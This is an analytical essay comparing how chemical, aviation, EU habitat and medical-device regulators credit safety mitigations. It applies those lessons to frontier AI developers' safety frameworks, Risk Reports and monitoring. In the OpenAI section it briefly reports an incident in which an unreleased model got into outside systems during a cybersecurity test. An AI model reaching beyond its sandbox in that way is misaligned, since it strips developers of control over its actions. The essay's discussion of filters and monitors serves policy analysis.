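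In the worst-case analysis, a plant may count passive mitigation that would survive the accident, but no active mitigation. For a toxic gas, the analyst assumes that the largest amount held in any one vessel escapes over ten minutes. For example, a tank holding 5,000 kilograms would release 500 kilograms a minute. If the tank is in a building that would let out only half the gas in that time, the analyst may use 250 kilograms a minute. The analyst may not count an automatic spray that would wash half the gas out of the air, however good its test record.

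According to EPA's *Must I anticipate a specific cause for the worst-case scenario*, the analyst does not have to name a cause for the worst case. This makes the condition that a mitigation survive the event a little odd, because whether a wall survives depends on what happened to the tank. The condition is easiest to apply where the tank is the threat. If a bursting tank would flatten the wall around it, the wall does not count.

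Plants also analyse alternative scenarios, which are less extreme and more likely accidents. Both kinds of mitigation may count in these scenarios if they can withstand the event that caused the release and would still work, according to the text reproduced in FindLaw's *Alternative release scenario analysis*. The spray can therefore count in this analysis but not in the other, much as a commercial pump can count in a nuclear plant's risk model but not in its design-basis analysis.

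Excluding active equipment makes sense for a worst case. A spray needs water, power and a working detector, and an accident bad enough to empty a tank could disable any of them. But the line between active and passive equipment is less clear than the definitions suggest. Many containment walls have a drain for rainwater, and the wall will not hold a spill if a worker leaves the drain open.

The worst case also allows one measure that depends entirely on people. An operator may assume a smaller quantity if it has an administrative control, such as a written rule that a tank must stay half empty. EPA's reasons are that such controls have historically been reliable and that allowing them encourages plants to store less. The control also takes effect before the accident, so nobody has to act in an emergency. However, EPA requires the analyst to include anything that staff might add to the tank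 in an emergency, so a tank kept half empty to receive the contents of another can't be treated as half empty.

The choice of wall can matter a great deal for a gas that a plant keeps liquid by refrigeration. EPA's *Worst-case release scenarios with gases liquified by refrigeration* explains that if no passive system contains the spill, or if the contained pool is a centimetre deep or less, the analyst must treat the substance as a gas that escapes over ten minutes. If the pool is deeper, the analyst may treat the substance as a liquid that evaporates from the pool's surface, which is usually much slower.

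Suppose a tank holds 20 tonnes of refrigerated ammonia, or about 29 cubic metres. A wall enclosing 100 square metres would hold a pool about 29 centimetres deep, so the analyst may use the slower evaporation rate. A wall enclosing 3,000 square metres would hold the same ammonia in a pool just under a centimetre deep, so the analyst would have to assume that 2,000 kilograms of gas escaped every minute, as if there were no wall.

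According to EPA's *How many worst-case release scenarios must be analyzed*, to qualify for Program 1, the programme's lightest set of requirements, the owner must show that the worst-case release would not affect any public receptor, such as a home or a school. A well-placed wall could therefore reduce the estimated reach of a release and also relieve the plant of other safety duties, which is a good reason to be strict about what counts. The owner does the analysis, but the rules fix most of the assumptions, so the owner has limited room to argue for a better result.

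### Independent protection layers

To estimate how often a release would happen, which the worst-case rules do not cover, process engineers commonly use layer of protection analysis, a simplified form of risk assessment. They take one accident, estimate how often its initial cause occurs, and multiply that frequency by the chance that each protective measure fails.

An analyst can count a measure in this calculation only if it is an independent protection layer. It must be able to stop the accident by itself, and its success must not depend on whatever started the accident or on any other layer already counted. Engineers must also be able to test or audit it, because otherwise they would have no basis for its failure rate.

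To see why independence matters, imagine a tank that overflows if its level sensor sticks, which happens once in ten years. The plant has an alarm that prompts a worker to close a valve, and this fails one time in ten. It also has an automatic cut-off with its own sensor, which fails one time in 100. If the analyst counts both, the tank overflows once in 10,000 years:

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 per year.

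But suppose the alarm takes its reading from the sensor that has stuck. It will never sound in this accident, so the analyst has to remove it from the calculation. The calculated frequency of overflow is then once in 1,000 years. The same alarm might deserve full credit in an accident that started with a jammed valve.

### The pilot as a mitigation on the 737 MAX

In the Boeing 737 MAX, a single faulty sensor could cause a malfunction and also make it harder for the pilots to handle. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was part of the aircraft's flight control software. When a sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

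A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. In each crash, a false reading from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing had considered unintended activation during design. Manufacturers classify each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the class determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing classified unintended activation in normal flight as "major". According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), this classification assumed that the pilots would respond in time. They would notice the stabilizer moving, counteract it with the ordinary controls, and follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer if it kept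 moving.

The assumed response time was four seconds. ThePrint breaks this down into one second to recognise the failure and three to react, which is probably why some accounts, such as the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), give three seconds.

Counting the pilots' response as a mitigation directly affected the hardware. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, Boeing's assessment did not rate the failure as dangerous enough to require redundant features such as a second sensor. If Boeing had assumed that pilots would often respond too late, the failure would have been classed as more serious and MCAS would have needed a different design.

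### What Boeing tested

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the movement of the stabilizer. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and saw the nose drop. In the real flights, the false reading also activated the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first.

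The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts on the pilots. The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash faced the same malfunction. They switched off the stabilizer's electric motor and landed safely, but ThePrint reports that they took three minutes and 40 seconds to identify the problem and stop MCAS, which is 55 times the assumed four seconds.

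Boeing also had earlier evidence that four seconds might be optimistic. The House committee found a November 2012 email about a simulator session in which one pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds, while another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". Six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 repeated the finding. Boeing told the committee it could find no record of sharing them with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

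This test was small, and it took place during a progressively tightening turn, which is harder than ordinary flight. It showed that a trained test pilot could be too slow, which matters for a mitigation that has to work with every crew, but it did not show that most pilots would be. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that, in certification, certain failures that take pilots at least ten seconds to counter are considered catastrophic and require specific design safeguards.

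The four-second assumption followed accepted FAA standards, as Aviation Week points out, and an unfinished FAA review after the Lion Air crash found that Boeing had complied with the certification requirements. The standards were part of the problem, because they let Boeing count on pilots reacting at a speed that had not been properly measured. The House committee quotes the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, as finding no studies to support the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and react to a failure.

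Applying the doubled time margin from the NRC's abandoned rule on manual actions in fires would still have allowed only eight seconds, which was too little time for the slower test pilot. A realistic demonstration with all the alerts sounding would probably have been more useful than a larger multiplier.

### How the aviation rules changed

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It said that if a safety assessment for the 737 MAX or any other large American aircraft assumes that pilots will respond immediately and correctly, the manufacturer should consider every alert that could accompany the failure, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary to limit the harm if pilots respond differently. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for checking such assumptions, write those methods into its rules, and require displays that show pilots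 what to do first.

JATR (2019) acknowledged that the existing standards had served the industry well for decades, but recommended that the FAA re-examine how long pilots need to identify and respond to problems.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, including how the system might fail. This addresses one weakness the House committee had identified, that no specific rule required Boeing to share its simulator result. However, disclosing these details does not establish how fast an ordinary crew will react.

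Testing that is also difficult because professional test pilots are not typical airline pilots. *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation*, a paper from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), notes that industry guidance lacks detailed criteria for selecting a representative group of pilots and proposes best practices to fill the gap.

Boeing changed the 737 MAX software so that MCAS compares both sensors, and an FAA advisory board reviewed the new design (*Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX*, 2020). The pilots are still a mitigation if MCAS malfunctions, but one bad sensor should no longer make their intervention necessary.

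### People Over Wind and the screening stage

European habitat law can exclude a mitigation from an assessment even if everyone agrees it works. Under the EU's Habitats Directive, a public authority first screens a project for likely significant effects on a protected site. If the authority cannot rule these out on objective information, the project needs a full "appropriate assessment". The authority may then approve the project only if it will not harm the site's integrity, apart from a narrow exception for overriding public interests.

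*People Over Wind, Peter Sweetman v Coillte Teoranta* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2018) is the leading case on mitigation at the screening stage. Coillte, an Irish state-owned forestry company, planned to lay a cable connecting a wind farm to the electricity grid. The work could have released silt into the River Nore, home to a rare pearl mussel. As few as 300 adults may have remained, down from 20,000 in 1991, and they had not reproduced since 1970. Silt on the riverbed was preventing young mussels from establishing themselves.

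Coillte's consultants found that without protective measures the work could release silt into the water. Their report also analysed such measures. Coillte's programme manager concluded that no full assessment was necessary because of these measures and the distance to the protected sites. Coillte was both the developer and, under Irish regulations, the public authority responsible for the screening, so it adopted this conclusion itself.

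The wind farm already had planning permission from 2013, on condition that its builders keep silt out of watercourses, but that permission did not cover the cable. According to the Irish High Court, the protective measures for the cable were less strict than those the condition required. Coillte was therefore relying on new and weaker mitigations to avoid a new assessment.

The European court ruled that an authority may not take account of measures "intended to avoid or reduce the harmful effects" of a project at the screening stage. The court reasoned that if a developer needs such measures, the site is presumably at risk, which triggers a full assessment. The full assessment is also where the authority should analyse precisely whether the measures would work. If developers could rely on the measures at screening, they could avoid the full assessment.

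The stage matters because the full assessment is much more demanding. Its findings must be complete and remove all reasonable scientific doubt about the effects on the site, and the public has a right to take part. Coillte also accepted that the cable would need planning permission if it needed a full assessment. Under the ruling, an authority can still count silt barriers in full, but only after they have been properly examined in a full assessment.

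### Objections to the ruling

Some British planning lawyers criticised the court's reasoning. Local Government Lawyer's *Screening and mitigation measures* calls the court's main reason, that the analysis belongs in the full assessment, "not really a reason". This criticism has some force, because the question before the court was where the analysis belonged. The argument that mitigation implies a risk is not conclusive either, since a careful developer might install a silt barrier on a project that would have been harmless without one. The concern about circumvention is more convincing, and Coillte's own screening illustrates it.

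Others objected to the practical effect. Pinsent Masons, in *CJEU*, considered the ruling inconsistent with earlier British case law. Cornerstone Barristers, in *Mitigation measures must be IGNORED when carrying out screening assessments*, expected many more projects to need a full assessment. Developers can no longer avoid that assessment by designing good protection into their projects, so they have one less incentive to include it early, though they will still need it to pass.

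The ruling also leaves authorities to decide which measures are "intended" to protect a site. Scottish nature agency NatureScot's *Natura casework guidance* says that an authority may take account of features that are standard for all projects of the same type and not specifically aimed at protecting a European site. If every road project has to include a settling pond for dirty water, the pond may count at screening, but an identical pond that the developer added to protect the mussels may not. Because the test depends on a measure's purpose, developers have a reason to describe their mitigations as standard practice.

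JD Supra's *The Canterbury and Crondall Cases* describes two later cases in which British courts took a pragmatic approach to the ruling and were willing to use their discretion where an authority had not complied.

The NRC's 2026 proposal on change screening would do nearly the opposite by letting a mitigation help show that a change needs no approval. The European court's worry about circumvention applies there too, although the proposal has safeguards that Coillte's screening lacked.

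### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise future changes to a medical device along with the device itself, if the manufacturer's original application includes a predetermined change control plan describing them. Without a plan, the manufacturer would normally have to send the FDA a new submission for each significant change. This is awkward for software that uses artificial intelligence, which the manufacturer may want to retrain whenever it has better data. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) notes that these plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time.

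The plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- a method for developing, validating and implementing them;
- an assessment of their impact, including their benefits and risks.

For example, the FDA might authorise software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays from two brands of scanner, where it finds 95 per cent of cases. The plan would let the manufacturer retrain the software for a third brand. It would specify how the manufacturer will collect new images, keep test images separate from training images, and compare the new version with the old one. The new version would have to find at least 95 per cent of cases on every brand, without raising more false alarms than before.

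If the retrained version finds 96 per cent of cases on the original scanners but only 91 per cent on the new one, the plan does not allow its release. If it passes on all three, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. The impact assessment should already have covered less obvious problems, such as whether training on the new images makes the software worse for patients who are poorly represented in them.

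The plan can also include mitigations. For example, the manufacturer might foresee that blurred images will cause mistakes and include a filter that rejects them, with a test to check that it does not also reject usable images of very ill patients. In nuclear terms, the filter would be part of the original licensing basis before anyone had built it. If the manufacturer thinks of the filter only after authorisation, the plan does not cover it, and the manufacturer has to determine under the ordinary rules whether the change is significant enough to require a new submission.

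The arrangement saves time for both sides, but the FDA has to judge the tests before there are any results. The plan also has to be specific, because a promise to "improve accuracy" would give the regulator little to review, but not so specific that it covers only one scanner and is out of date when the next appears. A plan is narrower than the approved programmes the NRC has proposed for methods of analysis, because it has to list the changes themselves.

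The FDA published draft guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in April 2023 and the final version in December 2024. Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025) observed that the final version broadened the title from machine learning to artificial intelligence but hardly changed which modifications were suitable or what a plan should contain. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* mentions a separate draft from August 2024 that applies the same idea to devices without AI.

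The FDA reissued the AI guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, it covers the agency's three main routes to market: premarket approval for the riskiest devices, 510(k) clearance for devices similar to existing ones, and De Novo classification for new, less risky types. It also explains what the labelling must include, how the plan fits into the manufacturer's quality system, and when a change still requires a new submission. EU law has a comparable arrangement for some AI systems.

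### The four regimes compared

The portable flood pump from the earlier nuclear examples would be treated differently under each of these approaches. It would not count in a chemical plant's worst-case analysis because it needs fuel and a worker, but it could count in an alternative scenario if its shed stayed dry. A reviewer applying the lessons of the 737 MAX would want to see workers connect the pump while the plant's other alarms were sounding. Under the reasoning in People Over Wind, the operator could count the pump in a full assessment but could not use it to avoid one. Under a plan like those for medical devices, the regulator could have approved the pump at the start if the operator had thought of it then.

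| Regime | What must be shown | At what stage | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants, worst case | The mitigation is passive and would survive the accident; limits on stored quantity also count | Hazard assessment | The plant's owner, using assumptions fixed by EPA rules |
| Chemical plants, alternative scenarios | The mitigation, active or passive, would survive the triggering event and still work | Hazard assessment | The plant's owner, with more choice of scenario |
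| Aircraft | Pilots would recognise the failure and correct it in time; NTSB wants this to include the effect of all accompanying alerts | Design certification | The manufacturer makes the assessment and the FAA accepts or rejects it |
| EU protected habitats | With the mitigation, no reasonable scientific doubt remains that the site will be unharmed | Full assessment, not screening | The responsible public authority, subject to the courts |
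| US medical devices with a change plan | The change is in the plan and passes the plan's tests | Approval of the plan with the original application, then testing before each release | The FDA approves the plan and the manufacturer applies it |

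## What serves as the licensing basis for a frontier AI model?

A frontier AI model has no licensing basis in the nuclear sense. The nearest equivalent is a set of documents that the developer writes, largely approves itself and can rewrite. Governments have started to give some of these documents legal force. According to Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU AI Act all call for developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. A duty to publish is weaker than a licence because a developer can meet it without anyone outside the company agreeing that the model is safe enough to use.

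Without a licence, there is also no fixed starting point. The NRC issues a licence on a specific date and based on specific documents, so an engineer can check whether those documents included a particular pump. When an AI developer adds a monitor to a model already in use, no licence prevents it from counting the monitor in its next assessment. A dispute is more likely when the developer wants to replace or drop a mitigation that an earlier assessment relied on.

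### The documents and who controls them

The most general of these documents is the safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. All twelve frameworks include mitigations for models in use and provisions for updating the framework. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

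A developer publishes a system card when it releases a model. The card describes that model, typically covering test results and the mitigations in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that only its staff use. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that a Risk Report goes further than a system card by assessing the overall level of risk and giving the company's reasons for going ahead. Both documents resemble a nuclear safety analysis report.

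Risk Reports give mitigations credit in the nuclear sense. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to analyse the risk left "after accounting for our mitigations", meaning those in place on a date no more than 30 days before publication. A filter that Anthropic installed last month can therefore receive credit on the same terms as one it has run for two years.

OpenAI recently adopted safety cases. Its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees, and public release. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

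| Document | Who writes it | Who approves it | Does it name the mitigations? | Does it bind? | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | The developer; at Anthropic, the board | Some do, often in general terms | Voluntary, unless a law refers to it | The developer |
| System card | The developer | The developer | Usually, as of the release | It mainly records what the developer did | The developer, with each release |
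| Anthropic's Risk Report | Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, as of a stated date | Anthropic promises to follow it or report deviations | Anthropic, in later reports |
| OpenAI's safety case | OpenAI | OpenAI's own reviewers | It has to, if the argument relies on them | Company policy | OpenAI |
| Framework under SB 53 | The developer | The developer, which must then publish it | It describes the developer's approach to risk | Yes, with fines | The developer |
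| Framework and Model Report under the EU Code | The developer | The developer, which supplies the framework to the EU's AI Office | Probably, in the Model Report | The AI Act binds; signing the Code is one way to comply | The developer |

Anthropic's approval procedure is unusually detailed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

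Outside review is required only if a model can automate AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. The trust can also request a review. The reviewers publish their opinion but have no veto under the policy, and they have 30 days to comment on a report that the board may already have considered. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

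### How Anthropic's policy specifies mitigations

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It is most specific about models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. For these models Anthropic promises to keep:

- classifiers, which are filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers, at least as robust as the first set it deployed;
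- access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters;
- testing by its own attackers, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and intelligence about threats;
- a number of security controls.

The policy expressly allows substitutes. Specifics may change, but Anthropic will keep "equally or more robust" measures and publish updates in its Risk Reports.

Deciding what is equally robust can be difficult. Suppose a developer has a filter that blocks 95 of 100 test attacks before the user sees an answer. It replaces the filter with a monitor that reads conversations afterwards, catches 97 of the same 100 attacks and bans the user within an hour. The monitor catches more attacks, but by then a user who needed only one answer has it. Section 50.59 would require a nuclear operator to consider whether the new equipment can fail with a new kind of result, and the operator could not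 offset that against a better catch rate. Anthropic's policy leaves the company to decide whether the monitor is as robust as the filter.

The policy also contains something like change screening. Once a Risk Report describes a mitigation, Anthropic will either keep its practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, which is close to the nuclear test of a "more than minimal" increase. The policy's reporting interval of three to six months is much shorter than the NRC's maximum of 24 months. But a nuclear operator must apply for an amendment if a change fails the test, and there is no equivalent body to which Anthropic must apply.

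Anthropic's promises for more advanced capabilities are less about particular safeguards. If AI systems become able to sabotage important work, Anthropic will describe their capabilities, its monitoring and the level of risk. If they can automate AI research, it will pursue ambitious security projects, keep central logs of its development work and use AI to search those logs for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic found that a list of controls for future models was "overly rigid", so it prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue. This is closer to the British approach to nuclear safety than to the American one.

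Anthropic has also planned for something like a compensatory measure. Its October 2024 plans, posted on its policy updates page, described vetting partners whose work requires adjustments to the standard safeguards, which would act as a "compensating control" (Anthropic, 2026). A nuclear compensatory measure ends when the operator repairs the equipment, but no equivalent repair would end a partner's exemption.

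### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the general pattern

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, covers severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. According to the extracts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI placed its Astra model in the "Critical" category for cybersecurity in September 2026.

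Because this standard describes a result, OpenAI could replace one safeguard with another, such as a filter with a monitor, as long as the remaining risk was still small enough. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought version 2 explained more clearly than its predecessor how tests and mitigations fit together, but complained that its sections on safeguards generally did not specify a level of assurance. Without one, two reviewers could disagree about whether the same filter meets the standard. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

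OpenAI's November post describes more concrete measures. During training, the company keeps its frontier models off the live internet and isolates them with sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers. It restructured its research systems this way after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which an unreleased OpenAI model got into outside systems during a cybersecurity test. The changes came more than a year after OpenAI published version 2 of the framework. In August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was preparing another version. A nuclear engineer would recognise this sequence, in which an incident leads to new equipment and then to new paperwork. The difference is that OpenAI can count the new measures in a safety review whether or not the framework mentions them.

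Google DeepMind built version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Separate sets of levels cover deliberate misuse, machine learning research, and models that act against their developers' intentions. The definition assumes that mitigations will reduce the risk but does not specify which ones, so by itself it does not require a particular filter or rule out an equivalent one.

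Vague wording is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Developers tended to promise future mitigations instead of specifying them in advance, and used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, which suggests that much of the shortfall is avoidable.

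These scores predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and involve considerable judgement. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that companies may do more or less than they write down. A developer with a low score could run excellent filters. The written description still matters for the question of credit, because if a framework promises only "appropriate safeguards", an outsider cannot tell whether the developer has replaced a mitigation or never promised it.

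Leaving mitigations open is defensible. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. They now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own, and a fixed list of safeguards for chat programs would have left out much of what these agents need. The nuclear industry deals with this problem by amending its list of safeguards.

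### When a promise becomes law

SB 53 makes a developer's own commitments legally binding by requiring each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its frontier models. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether its models' capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues report that the framework must also cover internal use of models, and that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. They add that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

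The nearest nuclear equivalent to an AI developer's promise under SB 53 is an operator's promise in a docketed letter, which becomes part of the current licensing basis even if the NRC has not checked the equipment concerned. SB 53 likewise makes a promise enforceable without requiring a regulator to judge it adequate. However, an AI developer has more freedom to choose what to promise, because an operator typically makes its promise in response to a bulletin or an enforcement action, which gives the NRC some influence over the subject.

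Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks could encourage them to write vaguer ones, unless the law or the regulator also demands specific content. Suppose one developer promises that its filter will block at least 95 per cent of a published set of attacks, and another promises to apply "appropriate safeguards". If both filters later block only 90 per cent, only the first developer has clearly broken its promise.

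Developers whose models pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act by signing the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office frameworks that meet the Code's criteria. For example, they must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The Code also requires safety and security reports, called Model Reports. Williams and Freund consider Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with the Code's requirements for Model Reports and with the quarterly reports on catastrophic risk that SB 53 mandates.

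A developer's best-known policy may not be the one it uses to meet these laws. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover SB 53 and the EU Code, and said it would update the document as requirements change. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law.

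OpenAI's governance framework covers harmful manipulation, but version 2 of its Preparedness Framework tracks only biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Similarly, Anthropic's table of dangerous capabilities has no row for cyberattacks. Whether a developer has promised to keep a particular filter, and whether anyone can enforce that promise, may therefore depend on which of its documents mentions the filter.

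### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. This clearly implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not put those measures in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this language.

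Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- *The thresholds were ambiguous.* Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still unclear.
- *Governments had moved slowly.* Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Political attention had shifted towards competitiveness and growth instead.
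- *Some later requirements might be impossible for one company to meet.* The research organisation RAND has a scale of security levels for protecting a trained model from theft. Its report calls the top level "currently not possible" and says that reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies.

These stem from a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It considered defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

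Williams and Freund describe another reason. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. A nuclear plant operator with a weak pump has a similar incentive to call the pump operable.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Protection against theft by hostile states, previously a requirement for a later stage, became a recommendation. Anthropic now promises to delay development in two cases. The first is if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The second is if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it cannot match their safety. Version 3.1,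 in April, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

Smaller rewrites had already shown how much control the company has over its policy. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, which the company said would avoid rushed testing. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the misuse it feared involved large numbers of outside users, and that few employees could steal a model.

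Both explanations are plausible, and Anthropic published both changes. But a nuclear operator that missed a deadline in its technical specifications would have to ask the NRC for more time.

### Was the old pledge worth keeping?

Critics objected to the loss of the pledge and to what it implied about Anthropic's other promises. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, drew a long discussion on the forum LessWrong. One commenter reported that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him the policy bound the company. Another argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepted that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to change course, but saw the rewrite as the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government.

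The pledge had always been conditional, and Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. In the original policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent mitigations. Many readers still took the pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic did not correct them.

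They still think that dropping it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public pledge would have brought scrutiny, and a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high and then justifies deployment will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent in return, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

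On balance, Williams and Freund prefer the new version. In their view, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the pledge and used the escape clause, or dropped the pledge and explained why. Using the escape clause would have tempted it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also argue that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Several commenters on Karnofsky's post agreed.

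One reply in that discussion defended the rewrite by arguing that we should expect any new kind of risk management to change dramatically. That is true, and nuclear licensing bases change constantly too. The more serious objection is that Anthropic's policy requires it to persuade its own board, after consulting the trust, whereas a nuclear operator that finds a licence requirement too expensive has to persuade the NRC, and in some cases members of the public can demand a hearing.

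### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The comparison works best as an argument for demonstrating safety before operating. Anthropic recommends something close to a licensing system for the industry, in which third parties would ideally decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether each case is adequate, possibly under national regulation. OpenAI has proposed that developers show adequate safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold, starting with proof that they can monitor the system well enough. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI Is Ready to Give Up Superintelligence If Humanity Cannot Control It*, the company wants this partly so that careful developers do not suffer commercially.

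A licensing system would also address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge. A nuclear operator that shuts down to install a pump loses money, but its competitors need licences too and cannot run without pumps either. Karnofsky wrote that things might be different if there were political will for "treating AI like nuclear power", but he did not think there was. Under the present system, a developer can even benefit from its competitors' weakness by arguing that its own model adds little to a risk that already exists. Stelling and colleagues warn that all developers' standards could decline if each measures itself against the others.

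The comparison with reactors is weaker on engineering. A reactor is largely fixed, and its operator modifies it piece by piece, whereas developers frequently replace models and retrain the filters around them. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic expected to update its classifiers regularly with data from monitoring, incidents and outside testers. If a developer had to seek approval for every update, it might leave a known weakness open while it waited. The American system for medical devices may be a better precedent, because the regulator approves in advance a method for testing future changes. Anthropic's promise of "equally or more robust" measures resembles this approach, but without a regulator or an agreed test.

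AI developers also lack long failure records. Stelling and colleagues point out that safety practice in older industries grew largely out of accidents. A developer cannot safely learn that way if the first serious accident might be irreversible. Careful studies can also go out of date before they finish. Anthropic reported that its biological trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. Nuclear analysts had a milder shortage of data on FLEX equipment. They had test records from 99 plants but still could not agree how much credit to give it.

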